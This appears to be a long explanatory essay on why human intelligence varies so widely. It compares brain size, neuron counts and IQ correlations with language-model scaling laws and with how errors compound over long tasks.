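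Alexander then describes how damage could produce a wide range of intelligence. He invents a "Zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If humans are that far beyond other animals, mutations can leave a person much less able than Einstein but still well above a chimpanzee. On this scale, an AI that took five years to reach 20 and continued at the same rate would need more than 37 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

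He also worries that if evolution raised intelligence so far above the chimpanzee level in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up. The damage reply doesn't weaken that inference, because the difference between species comes from design.

In a comment on *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, Beren took a view similar to Alexander's, that human performance ranges from zero to a high peak because it is much easier to harm a brain than to improve it. He was surprised that people don't cluster more tightly near the peak, and wondered what would happen if researchers randomly damaged the architecture and training of AI models. The experiment would show how much variation random faults cause in one artificial design, though brains might tolerate faults better or worse.

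Another commenter there thought the human range was quite narrow. He cited the psychologist David Wechsler's 1935 comparisons of the best and worst of every thousand people on abilities with absolute scales, including running. The best were often only about two to three times as good as the worst. Damage may well cause this spread, but the commenter had yet to see anyone derive that figure from mutation rates, or explain why the best aren't 10 or 100 times as good as the worst.

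## The reply that small brain differences can have large effects

On the large-effects reply, human brains are alike, but step 3 is false: it doesn't follow that abilities must be close together. Ability can be very sensitive to small changes in the brain, according to this reply, whether those changes come from damage, harmless variation or upbringing. How far a harmful mutation lowers someone's ability depends on this sensitivity.

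### Whales and mice

In the Slate Star Codex essay that criticised Grace's explanation, Alexander suggested that humans may be so far beyond other animals that even a little variation among humans is a lot. On his invented Zoological IQ, a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Einstein is therefore further above the average person than the average person is above a mouse, and a tenth of his score equals a chimpanzee's whole score.

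Alexander thinks human intelligence may have evolved the way the size of whales did. Two subspecies of blue whale, he writes, differ in size by more than an elephant differs from a bacterium. Whales had a niche where great size was useful and a body that could be scaled up, and once they had evolved to be so large, a modest difference between them was huge by the standards of other animals.

The analogy works only if we subtract sizes instead of dividing them. An elephant weighs more than a trillion times as much as a bacterium, and no adult blue whale outweighs another by anything close to that factor. Alexander finds the same ambiguity in the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. He gives values of 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if we subtract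 (5 units against 2), but smaller if we divide (a factor of 3 against a factor of 5). He says he doesn't know which method to use, and the quotients alone don't show which is right.

He also looked at brain volume, which ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men, a span of 450. Chimpanzees have 275 to 500, so the smallest of the men's brains was 550 to 775 cubic centimetres larger than a chimpanzee's. Alexander calls the two distances about equal, partly because chimpanzees weigh less than people. But nobody claims that the man with the smallest brain was close to a chimpanzee in ability, so the comparison mostly shows that volume is a poor measure of intelligence. Alexander suspects that volume understates the human range, because most harmful mutations would make a brain less efficient without shrinking it. He found the whole idea hard to believe but had little evidence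 against it.

### Beren's puzzle

In *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022), Beren Millidge compares brains with machine learning models, whose prediction error falls slowly and regularly as they grow, a relationship called a scaling law. He sees a similar pattern across species, where it takes many more neurons to make an animal noticeably smarter. Human brains differ less than twofold in size, so by this pattern people should barely differ in ability. Yet he believes that people 3 standard deviations above the mean produce most intellectual advances, while people 3 standard deviations below it struggle with simple intellectual tasks.

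In the discussion of *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, one reader said there is no good reason to expect brains to follow the scaling laws found in machines. Beren answered that he was relying mainly on the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's work on neuron counts across species. That work reasonably supports a rough trend, but it doesn't give an exponent for humans, so the calculation below uses one from language models.

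### What 20% more parameters achieve

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that, with enough training data,

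L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model, loosely comparable to connections between neurons) and N_c is a constant. The constant cancels when we compare two sizes. For a model with 20% more parameters,

L(1.2N) / L(N) = 1.2^−0.076 ≈ 0.986,

so the loss is about 1.4% lower. If 1 SD of brain size is about 10%, this corresponds to a person 2 SDs above the mean. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5%, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many.

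Later work changed the formula. Kaplan's version lets the loss fall towards zero, but some text is unpredictable however good the model is. A 2022 law known as Chinchilla adds a floor, and Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected its constants:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658,

where D is the number of training tokens. The exponent on size is much larger than Kaplan's, but it applies only to the middle term. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, the three terms are 1.817, 0.081 and 0.075. Adding 20% more parameters shrinks the middle term by 6%. That lowers the total loss by only 0.25%, or 3% of the part above the floor.

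*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found another error in the Chinchilla law, which treats the effects of model size and data as independent. Their law raises the sum of the size and data terms to a further power, so extra data helps a larger model more. Its prediction errors are 1.5 to 3 times smaller than Chinchilla's. If brains worked this way, a slightly larger brain would benefit more from the same schooling.

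No particular exponent deserves much weight. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) gives an example in which two curves fit the data almost equally well, but their predictions of the computing power needed to reach a given loss far outside the data differ 75-fold. But a 20% change in size is a much shorter extrapolation. For a 20% increase to lower the loss by even 10%, the exponent in Kaplan's formula would have to be about 0.58, more than seven times the measured value. So Beren's premise holds if brains resemble language models at all.

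### Ways out of the puzzle

Beren offers four resolutions and thinks the truth is mostly a combination of two: loss is a poor guide to ability, and people differ for reasons other than brain size.

If loss is a poor guide, humans may be at a point where a tiny drop in loss makes many new tasks solvable. Suppose each 20% increase in brain size lowers the loss by a fixed amount, and each drop multiplies the number of solvable tasks by 1.2. The slow fall in loss and the fast growth in tasks then cancel out, so the number of solvable tasks grows in proportion to brain size, as Beren describes. But a 20% larger brain then solves only 20% more tasks. Although that is much more than 1.4%, it doesn't look like the gap between a person who struggles with fractions and a person who invents calculus. To produce that gap, the number of solvable tasks would have to grow much faster, or the additional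 tasks would have to be unusually important.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues describe how a smooth loss curve could hide sudden gains in ability. They propose that models learn skills in separate chunks, the most frequently used ones first. A skill that matters for one token in 100,000 hardly changes the average loss, yet some problems may be impossible without it. A commenter on Beren's post similarly argued that the last small reductions in loss contain nearly all the intelligence. These arguments show that a small change in loss can accompany a large change in ability, but not that a slightly larger brain would gain the skills that matter.

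Beren's other favoured explanation overlaps with the damage reply. He suspects that harmful mutations add noise to the signals between neurons. Noise would harm thinking that takes many steps much more than object recognition, which the brain does in one rapid sweep. It would also explain why people with higher IQs tend to react slightly faster. If the brain accumulates evidence until it is sure enough to respond, a noisier brain has to accumulate evidence for longer. On this account, a person with no harmful mutations would be far more intelligent than anyone who has lived.

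One commenter explained why brain size could matter between species yet predict little among people. Comparing human brains, he wrote, is like training one AI model on many faulty computers, some of which waste electricity while others multiply numbers slightly wrong. Such faults can hide the effect of size among individuals, but they cancel out in averages across a whole species. Brain volume does correlate with IQ, but only modestly, as we would expect if he is right.

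Beren finds it less plausible that people have different brain architectures, each with its own scaling law. He thinks such differences would have shown up in brain scans and would sort people into distinct types instead of a smooth range. Kaplan and colleagues' results support him less than they first appear to. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones, but their formula predicts that a model with about a third fewer parameters would also have a 3% higher loss. Even a "weak" effect of shape can therefore exceed the effect of a 20% difference in size.

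Beren's *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025) makes this route less promising by arguing that scaling laws mainly reflect the data, provided the architecture is general enough to learn from it. Beren had earlier found architecture more plausible as an explanation of savants, people with an extraordinary specific ability, such as mental calculation, that usually comes at some cost to their general functioning.

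### Settings and motivation

The commenters' most useful addition was the idea of hyperparameters, the settings that an AI developer fixes before training. One is the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes its connections after each error. The equivalent in the brain might be how strongly a connection responds to the timing of two neurons' signals, which many genes could slightly raise or lower. Beren agreed that this explains a smooth range of ability better than separate architectures do. He added that small changes in these settings usually have little effect on large AI models, though brains may be less stable.

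Another commenter proposed that some people's synapses, the junctions between neurons, recover faster after each signal, and that a 10% faster cycle might be worth about 10% more neurons. But by Kaplan's formula, 10% more parameters lower the loss by only 0.7%, so a setting like recovery speed can explain large differences only if it does more than a slight increase in brain size would.

If a setting like the learning rate differed much between people, they should learn at clearly different speeds. The evidence is mixed:

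- Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, confirmed an earlier finding that students using educational software improve at very similar rates per practice opportunity.
- In a chemistry course, *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports a wide spread in what students knew at the start but only small differences in how fast they improved.
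- *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages* reports that the fastest of 36 people learning the programming language Python moved through the lessons two and a half times as quickly as the slowest, without sacrificing accuracy.

Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, objects that the original study left out what students learn from instruction before they start practicing. A student who understands the explanation at once and needs little practice can have the same measured rate as one who needs a lot. This is a serious flaw in the study as evidence about intelligence, because understanding things quickly is much of what people mean by the word.

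*Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* avoids part of the problem by testing learning that happens without instruction. In four experiments, everyone learned the hidden sequences, and nobody was consistently better at it than anyone else. The same people differed reliably in processing speed and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. These findings fit Beren's noise explanation better than the idea that people differ generally in how readily their connections change, though the learning result may be specific to sequences of movements.

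Motivation could also matter, because it affects what a person learns from. One commenter's eight-year-old interrupted a dinner conversation to announce a discovery about exponents. A child who thinks about mathematics all day gets far more practice than a classmate. Kaplan and colleagues found that when data is the limit, a language model's loss scales as the amount of data to the power −0.095, so ten times the data lowers the loss by about 20%. People can differ tenfold in how much they practise something, which is far more than they differ in brain size. Beren replied that general intelligence is partly independent of interest in any one subject. The correlations between very different tests support him, but they don't rule out a general liking for mental effort that gives some children more practice at almost everything.

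### How small errors compound

A small difference in reliability can become a large difference in results when a task has many steps. If a person has an independent probability p of getting each step right, and one uncorrected error ruins the task, the chance of getting through n steps is p^n.

| Steps | 98% reliable | 99% reliable | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% | 1.01 |
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 1.1 |
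| 100 | 13% | 37% | 2.8 |
| 500 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 160 |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate that the longest task someone can finish with probability s is about ln(s) / ln(p) steps, where p is the chance of getting each step right. For an even chance of success, the task can be 34 steps long at 98% reliability per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate doubles the length of the task, even though accuracy on a single step barely changes.

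The formula assumes that nobody notices a mistake. Suppose two people who are 98% and 99% reliable both catch and repair nine errors in ten. Their chances over 100 steps rise to 82% and 90%, and most of the gap disappears. If the less reliable person catches only half, that person's chance is 37%, while the other's is still 90%. So checking can shrink or widen the difference between people, and skill at checking probably matters more than the original error rate.

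Steps are also not always independent. Sinha and colleagues had language models keep a running total of numbers. The models became less accurate as they went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. Models that reasoned before answering avoided this effect. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) found that two models did worse on the same opening steps when the task had twice as many steps. Sinha and colleagues note that people, by contrast, usually improve with practice.

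Some human evidence comes from timed tasks, mostly in software. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that people succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. If their chance of failing had been the same in each minute, they would have succeeded on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be good at correcting mistakes, or that the average might mix people of different ability.

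The second possibility would mean that people differ a great deal. If half of them had an even chance of working for 20 minutes without failing, and the other half had an even chance of working for 12 hours without failing, together they would succeed on 48% of 90-minute tasks and 25% of 12-hour tasks. That is close to the real figures, even though each person's failure rate stays constant.

Ord later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), that failure rates fall during a task, and fall faster for humans than for AI. But Zhao proves that a curve of success against task length can't establish this, because differences between tasks can produce the same curve. So we can't tell from the human figures whether people's errors compound.

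A better test removes the need to combine steps. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit (2021) in Cambridge reports that problems from standard problem-solving tests became trivially easy when its researchers presented them already split into parts. *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood*, a follow-up study, reports that the new layout had most helped adults who were poor at solving unfamiliar problems. Those adults could do the parts but couldn't organise the whole. This is good evidence that people who are almost equal on simple steps can perform very differently on a complex problem. The cause needn't be accumulated slips, though, since a person who never finds the right way to divide a problem fails at the start.

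Compounding should matter most in long mental calculations and proofs, where each step depends on the last and mistakes are hard to see. It should matter less in programming, where running the program exposes many errors. In a search for one good idea, repeated attempts reduce the relative difference between people. If one person has a 1% chance of success on each attempt and another has a 2% chance, their chances of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts are 63% and 87%, so the second person's chance is no longer twice the first's but less than one and a half times as high.

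### Sums and products

*How many OOMs of compute span the human range?* (tickybob, 2025) assumed that ability is normally distributed, and a commenter described two models that give very different ranges. Ability might be the sum of many factors in the brain, such as the number of synapses per neuron and the insulation of nerve fibres, so that a strength in one makes up for a weakness in another. It might instead be the product of these factors, in which case one very poor factor would greatly reduce ability even if the others were good.

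Suppose ability depends on 100 independent factors, each equally likely to be 5% above or 5% below its normal value. A typical person has 50 good ones, and a person 3 SDs above the mean has 65. If ability is the sum of the factors, this person is 1.5% better than the typical one. If it is their product, the same physical differences make this person (1.05 / 0.95)^15, or about 4.5, times as able.

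A sum of many small independent factors has a normal distribution. If ability is a product of such factors, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms and is therefore normally distributed. Ability itself then has a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail.

This changes tickybob's estimate a lot. He converted every cause of differences in intelligence into an equivalent number of neurons. He took the SD of real neuron counts as 17% and used a low estimate that brain volume explains 5% of the variance in test scores. This gave an SD of 17% / √0.05, or 76%, in equivalent neurons. The most able of 10 billion people, 6.5 SDs above the mean, would then have about 6 times the median person's equivalent neurons. But on that normal curve, about 9% of people would have a negative number. A log-normal curve with the same relative spread has no negative values, and it puts the top person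 at about 80 times the median.

The bell shape of IQ scores can't show which model is right. tickybob took it as evidence for a sum, but it comes partly from the publishers' adjustment of the scores. That adjustment makes scores bell-shaped for any distribution of ability, including a log-normal one, as long as the test ranks people in order of ability. Even unadjusted scores depend on how many easy and hard questions the publisher included.

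Genetic effects that add up on the IQ scale don't settle it either, because they could be multiplying some underlying ability whose logarithm the test reflects. Heavy-tailed achievements, such as a few scientists writing most of the important papers, don't settle it for a different reason. Another commenter pointed out to Beren that normally distributed ability can produce results with very heavy tails if results depend on it steeply enough.

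### Does the choice of tasks exaggerate the range?

Beren's remaining explanation is that the differences between people are tiny and only seem large because of the tasks we look at. Test makers have little use for a question that everybody gets right or everybody gets wrong. Suppose that, out of 1,000 tasks, everyone can do 900 and nobody can do 50. The least able person can do none of the remaining 50, and the most able can do all of them. The most able person can do less than 6% more tasks than the least able, but on a test made from only those 50 tasks, they would score 100% and 0%.

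Such selection certainly happens, which is another reason not to infer the absolute width of the human range from test scores. Beren still doubts that it is the whole explanation, because people also differ on tasks that matter, such as making technological advances. He is right that counting tasks can't settle how wide the range is. Recognising a cup and designing a vaccine each count as one task, so listing more objects to recognise would make the range look narrower. The range has a definite width only after someone specifies which tasks count and how much weight each gets.

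### Small advantages and uneven talents

Compounding doesn't easily explain the puzzle about talents that Beren raised in November 2025. If some people's neurons are slightly more reliable, those people should do better at every long and difficult task, though by more on some tasks than on others. That fits general intelligence well, but it doesn't explain a person who learns mathematics almost instantly and can't learn to draw.

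Beren's idea that practice widens small early differences might support this reply. At school, children see how quickly they learn each subject compared with their classmates, which steers them towards the subjects they do well in. He thinks this feedback loop is real but that initial learning speed matters more. As a boy he grasped new mathematics faster than classmates who did more homework, and he learned drawing more slowly than others who started at the same level.

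The loop also needs a small difference to start from, and it is unclear what could make one child's brain slightly better at something as narrow as drawing. Chance events in early development might cause this difference. Beren reasons that if they do, neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting points should also develop individual talents. He hasn't noticed this much, but he hasn't studied it systematically.

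## How much brains differ, and how much of intelligence that explains

Step 1 of the narrow-range argument is that human brains differ only by small amounts. Researchers can check this for anything they can weigh, scan or count. They can also check how closely each quantity correlates with test scores. This matters just as much, because near-equality in a quantity that has little to do with ability is hardly evidence that two people are close in ability.

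### Brain size

*Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) analysed scans of people aged 44 to 81. Their total brain volume averaged 1,168 cubic centimetres, with a standard deviation (SD) of 111, or 9.5% of the average. If brain volume follows a normal curve, 95% of these people had between about 950 and 1,385 cubic centimetres. A person 3 SDs above the average would have 1.8 times the brain volume of a person 3 SDs below it. Part of this spread comes from men having larger brains on average, and the sex difference the paper cites implies that the SD within each sex is closer to 8%.

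Post-mortem weights vary to a similar degree. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (Pittella, 2024) describes a series of 1,130 adults whose brains weighed between 900 and 1,720 grams. Extreme weights could come from illness, but *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers* (Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues, 2023) found nearly the same range in 43 donors with no history of cognitive decline. The lightest brain, from a woman of 87, weighed 976 grams, and the heaviest, from a man of 47, weighed 1,775 grams. For comparison, the heaviest of 42 chimpanzee brains in Pittella's review weighed 458 grams.

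Some features of the brain vary far more than its overall size. Many older people have white matter hyperintensities, small patches of altered tissue that appear bright on certain scans and are a common sign of brain ageing. In UK Biobank, their median volume was 2.6 cubic centimetres, and the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 3.8 cubic centimetres. Two brains of similar size can therefore differ several-fold in the volume of this altered tissue.

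### Where the 86 billion comes from

The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. It comes from Herculano-Houzel's group, which in 2009 counted the neurons of four men aged 50 to 71 and reported an average of 86.1 billion with an SD of 8.1 billion. The mathematician Alain Goriely objected that four brains can't support such a precise number. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, reconstructed the four counts from the published summary as 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. He then applied the standard formula for the uncertainty of an average:

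mean ± t × SD / √n = 86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1 / √4 ≈ 86 ± 13 billion,

where n is the number of brains and t is a multiplier that grows as the sample shrinks. The true average for such men could therefore be anywhere from about 73 to 99 billion.

The only other whole-brain count Goriely could find came from the neuroscientist Roberto Lent's group, which used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84. The women had between 62 and 72 billion neurons, with an average of 67 billion. Goriely considers whether age, sex, brain weight or laboratory error could explain the gap between the women's counts and the men's, and finds no clear answer. If neuron number rose in proportion to weight, the women's average would be 79 billion in brains as heavy as the men's. But among the five women, the second-heaviest brain had the fewest neurons.

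Lent replied in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He defended the estimate and stressed how hard post-mortem research on human brains is, though he also recommended caution in citing neuron numbers. The difficulty of this research explains why the samples are small, but it doesn't make a sample of four brains any more informative.

The narrow-range argument depends more on the spread of neuron counts than on their average, and four brains are even weaker evidence about the spread than about the average. The SD of their counts is 9% of the mean, which happens to match the figure for brain volume. But if neuron counts are normally distributed, these four are compatible with a true SD anywhere from about 5 to 30 billion neurons.

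### Two ways to count the cortex

Larger samples exist for the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that is important for reasoning and language. Pakkenberg and Gundersen (1997), in *Neocortical neuron number in humans*, counted neurons in 94 Danish brains and found averages of 19 billion in women and 23 billion in men. A later review from Pakkenberg's laboratory, *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014), gives the individual range as 14.7 to 32.0 billion. But Castro-Fonseca and colleagues found an average of only 10.2 billion, with an SD of 1.7 billion, and Pittella gives the range for their sample as 7.2 to 14.4 billion.

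The Danish team used stereology, which estimates a total from a small sample of intact tissue. A researcher slices the brain, takes slices at regular intervals, and counts the neurons inside small boxes of known size in them. The researcher then multiplies the density of neurons in the boxes by the volume of the cortex to get the total. In one variant, the researcher instead divides the count by the fraction of tissue sampled. Walløe and colleagues used this variant on the cerebrum (the cortex plus the white matter and deep structures beneath it) of four people. They counted between 272 and 347 neurons in each and estimated totals of 16 to 24 billion, so each counted neuron represented at least 49 million others.

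Castro-Fonseca and colleagues counted cells with the isotropic fractionator, a method Lent and Herculano-Houzel introduced in 2005. They cut the grey matter away from the white with a scalpel and ground it in detergent until only the cell nuclei remained whole. They stirred the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, stained their DNA, and counted the nuclei in a few drops. An antibody that sticks to a protein called NeuN then marked the nuclei that came from neurons. For example, if 100 millilitres of liquid held 2 million nuclei per millilitre, and 40% of the nuclei carried NeuN, the tissue contained 200 million cells, 80 million of them neurons.

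### Why the counts disagree

Both methods have known weaknesses. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* warns that grinding can destroy nuclei, which would make the fractionator's counts too low. It also notes that stereology can give wrong counts if the sampled slices don't represent the whole structure, or if a cell that spans two slices is counted twice. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues, who prefer their own method, point out that stereological counts of some cell types differ between studies by 100% to 300%.

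But neither method has to be wrong by a factor of two. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* compared the isotropic fractionator, an automated version of it and stereology on the visual cortex of one chimpanzee, and the results matched. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from how laboratories apply the methods and what they include. For example, Castro-Fonseca and colleagues left out the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus. For the four men in the 2009 study, Pittella gives 16.3 billion neurons in the cortex, while Castro-Fonseca and colleagues give 12.4 billion for the grey matter alone.

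The dispute over the average neuron count has little effect on comparisons between people. If a method misses a third of the neurons in every brain, a person with twice as many neurons as another will still appear to have twice as many. Both teams found that the highest count was about double the lowest.

An SD of 1.7 billion is 17% of the average, about twice the relative spread of brain volume. Some of that is probably measurement error. The cortical tissue that Castro-Fonseca and colleagues dissected had an SD of 23% in weight, whereas grey matter volume in UK Biobank's scans has an SD of 9%. Real differences between people's cortices are unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the researchers probably cut closer to the cortex in some brains than in others.

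Neuron number could still vary more than brain size does, because neuron density also differs between brains. Among the Danish men, the volume of the frontal cortex and the density of neurons in it each had an SD of 18%.

A twofold range is wider than the phrase "nearly identical brains" suggests, but by the language-model formula in the previous section, doubling a model's size lowers its prediction error by only 5%. Pittella cites 7.4 billion cortical neurons for one female chimpanzee, slightly more than the 7.2 billion in the cognitively healthy donor with the fewest in Castro-Fonseca and colleagues' study. The two studies may not have counted the same tissue, but if the numbers are roughly comparable, a person can have healthy human cognition with about as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee.

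### How closely brain volume goes with test scores

The first study to compare brain scans with IQ in healthy men reported a correlation of 0.51, which would mean that brain volume explains about a quarter of the variance in scores. Most later studies found much weaker correlations. *Intelligence and brain size in 100 postmortem brains* reports that published correlations range from about 0 to 0.6.

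Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, also give different figures. One from 2005 gave 0.33 and one from 2015 gave 0.24. The largest, *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022), combined 194 independent samples with more than 26,000 people. Because the result depends on which studies are included and how they are weighted, the researchers ran the analysis in every way they considered reasonable. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters of them were no higher than 0.26. Their best estimate is 0.24.

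They also found signs that researchers were more likely to report high correlations than low ones. In the 2015 data, published results averaged 0.30, while results the team obtained privately or from other unpublished sources averaged 0.17.

Gignac and Bates (2017), in *Brain volume and intelligence*, argue that the true correlation is about 0.40. Poor intelligence tests add random error to the scores, which weakens any correlation. They therefore took 32 samples of healthy adults from the 2015 data and graded the tests by number, variety and length. They also corrected for range restriction, which weakens a correlation when a sample contains too few people with very high or very low scores. The correlation was 0.21 for fair tests, 0.32 for good ones and 0.39 for excellent ones.

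This argument is sensible, and Pietschnig and colleagues also found stronger correlations with tests that measure g better. But the figure of 0.39 rests on only 565 people in 13 samples, and the correction doesn't account for unpublished results. UK Biobank offers a better check, because one team scanned everyone in the same way and the result doesn't depend on which small studies were published. Cox and colleagues applied a statistical model that separates g from the errors of four individual tests to these data, and found a correlation of 0.276, with a margin of error of about 0.02. In earlier UK Biobank data, a single two-minute reasoning test had given only 0.18 to 0.19, so better measurement raises the correlation considerably, as Gignac and Bates predict. Four short touchscreen tests are not an excellent measure of g by their standards, so the true correlation may be higher than 0.276,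 but it would have to be almost half as large again to reach 0.40. A true value between 0.25 and 0.35 seems most likely.

### A gap of 90 IQ points

Suppose we compare a large group of people with an IQ of 55 to a large group with an IQ of 145, a gap of 90 points, or 6 SDs. With a correlation of 0.276 between IQ and brain volume, the groups' average brain volumes should differ by 6 × 0.276, or about 1.7 SDs. If 1 SD is 9.5% of the average volume, the difference is about 16%. Within one sex it would be nearer 13%.

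| Correlation | Variance explained | SD of IQ among people with equal brain volume | Volume difference between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 14.9 | 6% |
| 0.24 | 6% | 14.6 | 14% |
| 0.276 | 7.6% | 14.4 | 16% |
| 0.40 | 16% | 13.7 | 23% |

The 16% difference in brain volume accompanies a huge difference in test scores but explains little of it. If we choose two groups whose brain volumes differ by 16%, their average IQs should differ by only about 7 points. The other 83 points in the first comparison come from something else, so that comparison supports the large-effects reply less strongly than it first seems to.

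As the third column also shows, if everyone had the same brain volume, the SD of IQ would fall from 15 to no lower than 14.4, and the human range would look almost unchanged. Brain volume is a poor guide to which of two people has the higher g. Picking the one with the larger brain would be right about 59% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss.

The share of variance explained describes a population and doesn't divide up the gap between two individuals. In many pairs, the higher scorer has the smaller brain. Pietschnig and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they suggest that if brain volume explains 16% of the variance, it accounts for 2.4 points of a 10-point gap between two people. Their arithmetic is also wrong, because 2.4 is 16% of 15, the standard deviation of IQ, not of 10.

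The calculation also extends a straight line much further than the data support. Cox and colleagues excluded people with neurological diseases and dropped measurements more than 4 SDs from the mean. Their sample therefore provides little evidence about people at the very bottom of the human range, where conditions such as microcephaly can greatly reduce brain size.

### Does size cause the difference?

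Larger brains might work better because they have more neurons, or because they have spare tissue that protects them as they age. Or a third factor, such as childhood illness, might both lower test scores and reduce brain growth.

The difference in brain size between the sexes is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra volume raises intelligence in the same way in everyone. Men's brains are about 1.4 SDs larger than women's, so a correlation of 0.276 would predict a difference of about 6 IQ points, but Cox and colleagues cite studies that find little or no difference in average intelligence. Something must make up for the smaller volume, and Castro-Fonseca and colleagues mention one candidate, a higher density of neurons in women's frontal lobes. Scientific American's *Does Brain Size Matter?* raises the same puzzle about the Danish neuron counts, in which men have 4 billion more cortical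 neurons than women. The true difference in neurons may be smaller, because Castro-Fonseca and colleagues found nearly equal totals (10.3 and 10.0 billion), although they had only 11 women.

Cox and colleagues found that several measures of grey and white matter together explained 13.6% of the variance in g among older participants but only 5.4% among the middle-aged. In another study that they cite, of 672 older people, a similar set of measures explained up to 21%, compared with about 12% for total brain size. Some brains deteriorate faster than others, and test scores fall along with them. The results for older people therefore partly reflect decline, and only partly reflect what separates more able from less able people in their prime. For differences among people in their prime, 5.4% is probably the more relevant number.

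But ageing isn't the whole explanation. Neuroskeptic's blog post *Smarter Children Have More Gray Matter 60 Years Later* (2013) describes a study of 588 Scots who took an IQ test at age 11 in 1947 and had a brain scan at 73. Those who had scored higher as children had a thicker cortex at 73. Their scores at 70 were also associated with cortical thickness, but childhood ability accounted for that link. Scores at 11 can't be a result of decline in old age, so at least some of the association must have an earlier origin. Their brain structure could have differed throughout life, or cleverer children could have gone on to live in ways that protected their brains.

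### Neuron number and IQ

If brain volume matters because bigger brains have more neurons, a direct count should predict IQ better than volume does. Danish researchers tested this on the brains of 50 men whose IQ scores from earlier in life were available. Using stereology, they found no correlation between IQ and the number of cells in the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cortex. IQ also had near-zero correlations with the numbers of three types of glia (the brain's supporting cells) and with the volumes of key areas of grey and white matter. It was only weakly correlated with brain weight.

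This is the most direct evidence available, but 50 brains are too few to rule out a modest relationship. If the correlation in the sample was exactly zero, the true value could still be between −0.28 and 0.28. A study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.24 about 60% of the time, and counting errors would make a miss more likely. The donors were also all men. The study does make it unlikely that neuron number explains a quarter or more of the variance.

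Evidence from disease and ageing also suggests that mental ability is only loosely related to the number of neurons. Walløe and colleagues report that people with severe Alzheimer's disease have a normal number of neurons in the neocortex, while people who had died of AIDS without dementia had significantly fewer than normal. The title of the study they cite for AIDS puts the loss at six billion. If both findings are right, a person can lose most mental abilities while keeping nearly all of these neurons, or remain mentally competent after losing billions. The Alzheimer's finding is in dispute, because Lent's group has linked changes in cell number to dementia. Healthy adults also lose some reasoning ability, working memory and processing speed as they age, yet Castro-Fonseca and colleagues found no fall in the number of cortical neurons between the ages of 25 and 87. Pakkenberg and Gundersen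 found a loss of about 10% between 18 and 93, but they had not examined the brains for early signs of disease.

Castro-Fonseca and colleagues note that the number of synapses, by contrast, falls in both old age and Alzheimer's disease. Perhaps intelligence depends more on these connections between neurons, which are much harder to count.

### Einstein's brain

The narrow-range argument often uses Einstein as its example. His brain weighed about 1,230 grams. The men in Castro-Fonseca and colleagues' study, whose average age was 57, had brains that averaged 1,304 grams, with an SD of 120. Einstein's was about 0.6 SDs lighter, which is unremarkable. Popular accounts describe it as 18% below average, but they use an average of 1,500 grams, which is high. Einstein was also 76 when he died. Pittella cites a loss of about half a percent of brain volume per year after 60, so Einstein's brain may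 well have been around 100 grams heavier when he was younger.

Einstein's parietal lobes, which help with spatial reasoning, were somewhat wider than normal, and some people have linked this to his mathematical ability. But every brain is unusual in some way. If an anatomist checks 20 independent features, and 5% of people count as unusual on each, the chance of finding at least one oddity in an ordinary brain is 64%. To show that wide parietal lobes matter, researchers would have to predict the difference and then find it in many gifted people. Einstein's brain was not unusually heavy, however, so outstanding ability doesn't require a large brain.

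### Regions, wiring and single cells

Overall brain size may be too crude a measure. The best-known attempt to be more specific is the parieto-frontal integration theory, which attributes differences in intelligence mainly to a network of frontal and parietal regions, parts of the temporal and occipital lobes, and the white matter that connects them. The theory is based on many brain-imaging studies, but no single region appeared in more than 60% of them.

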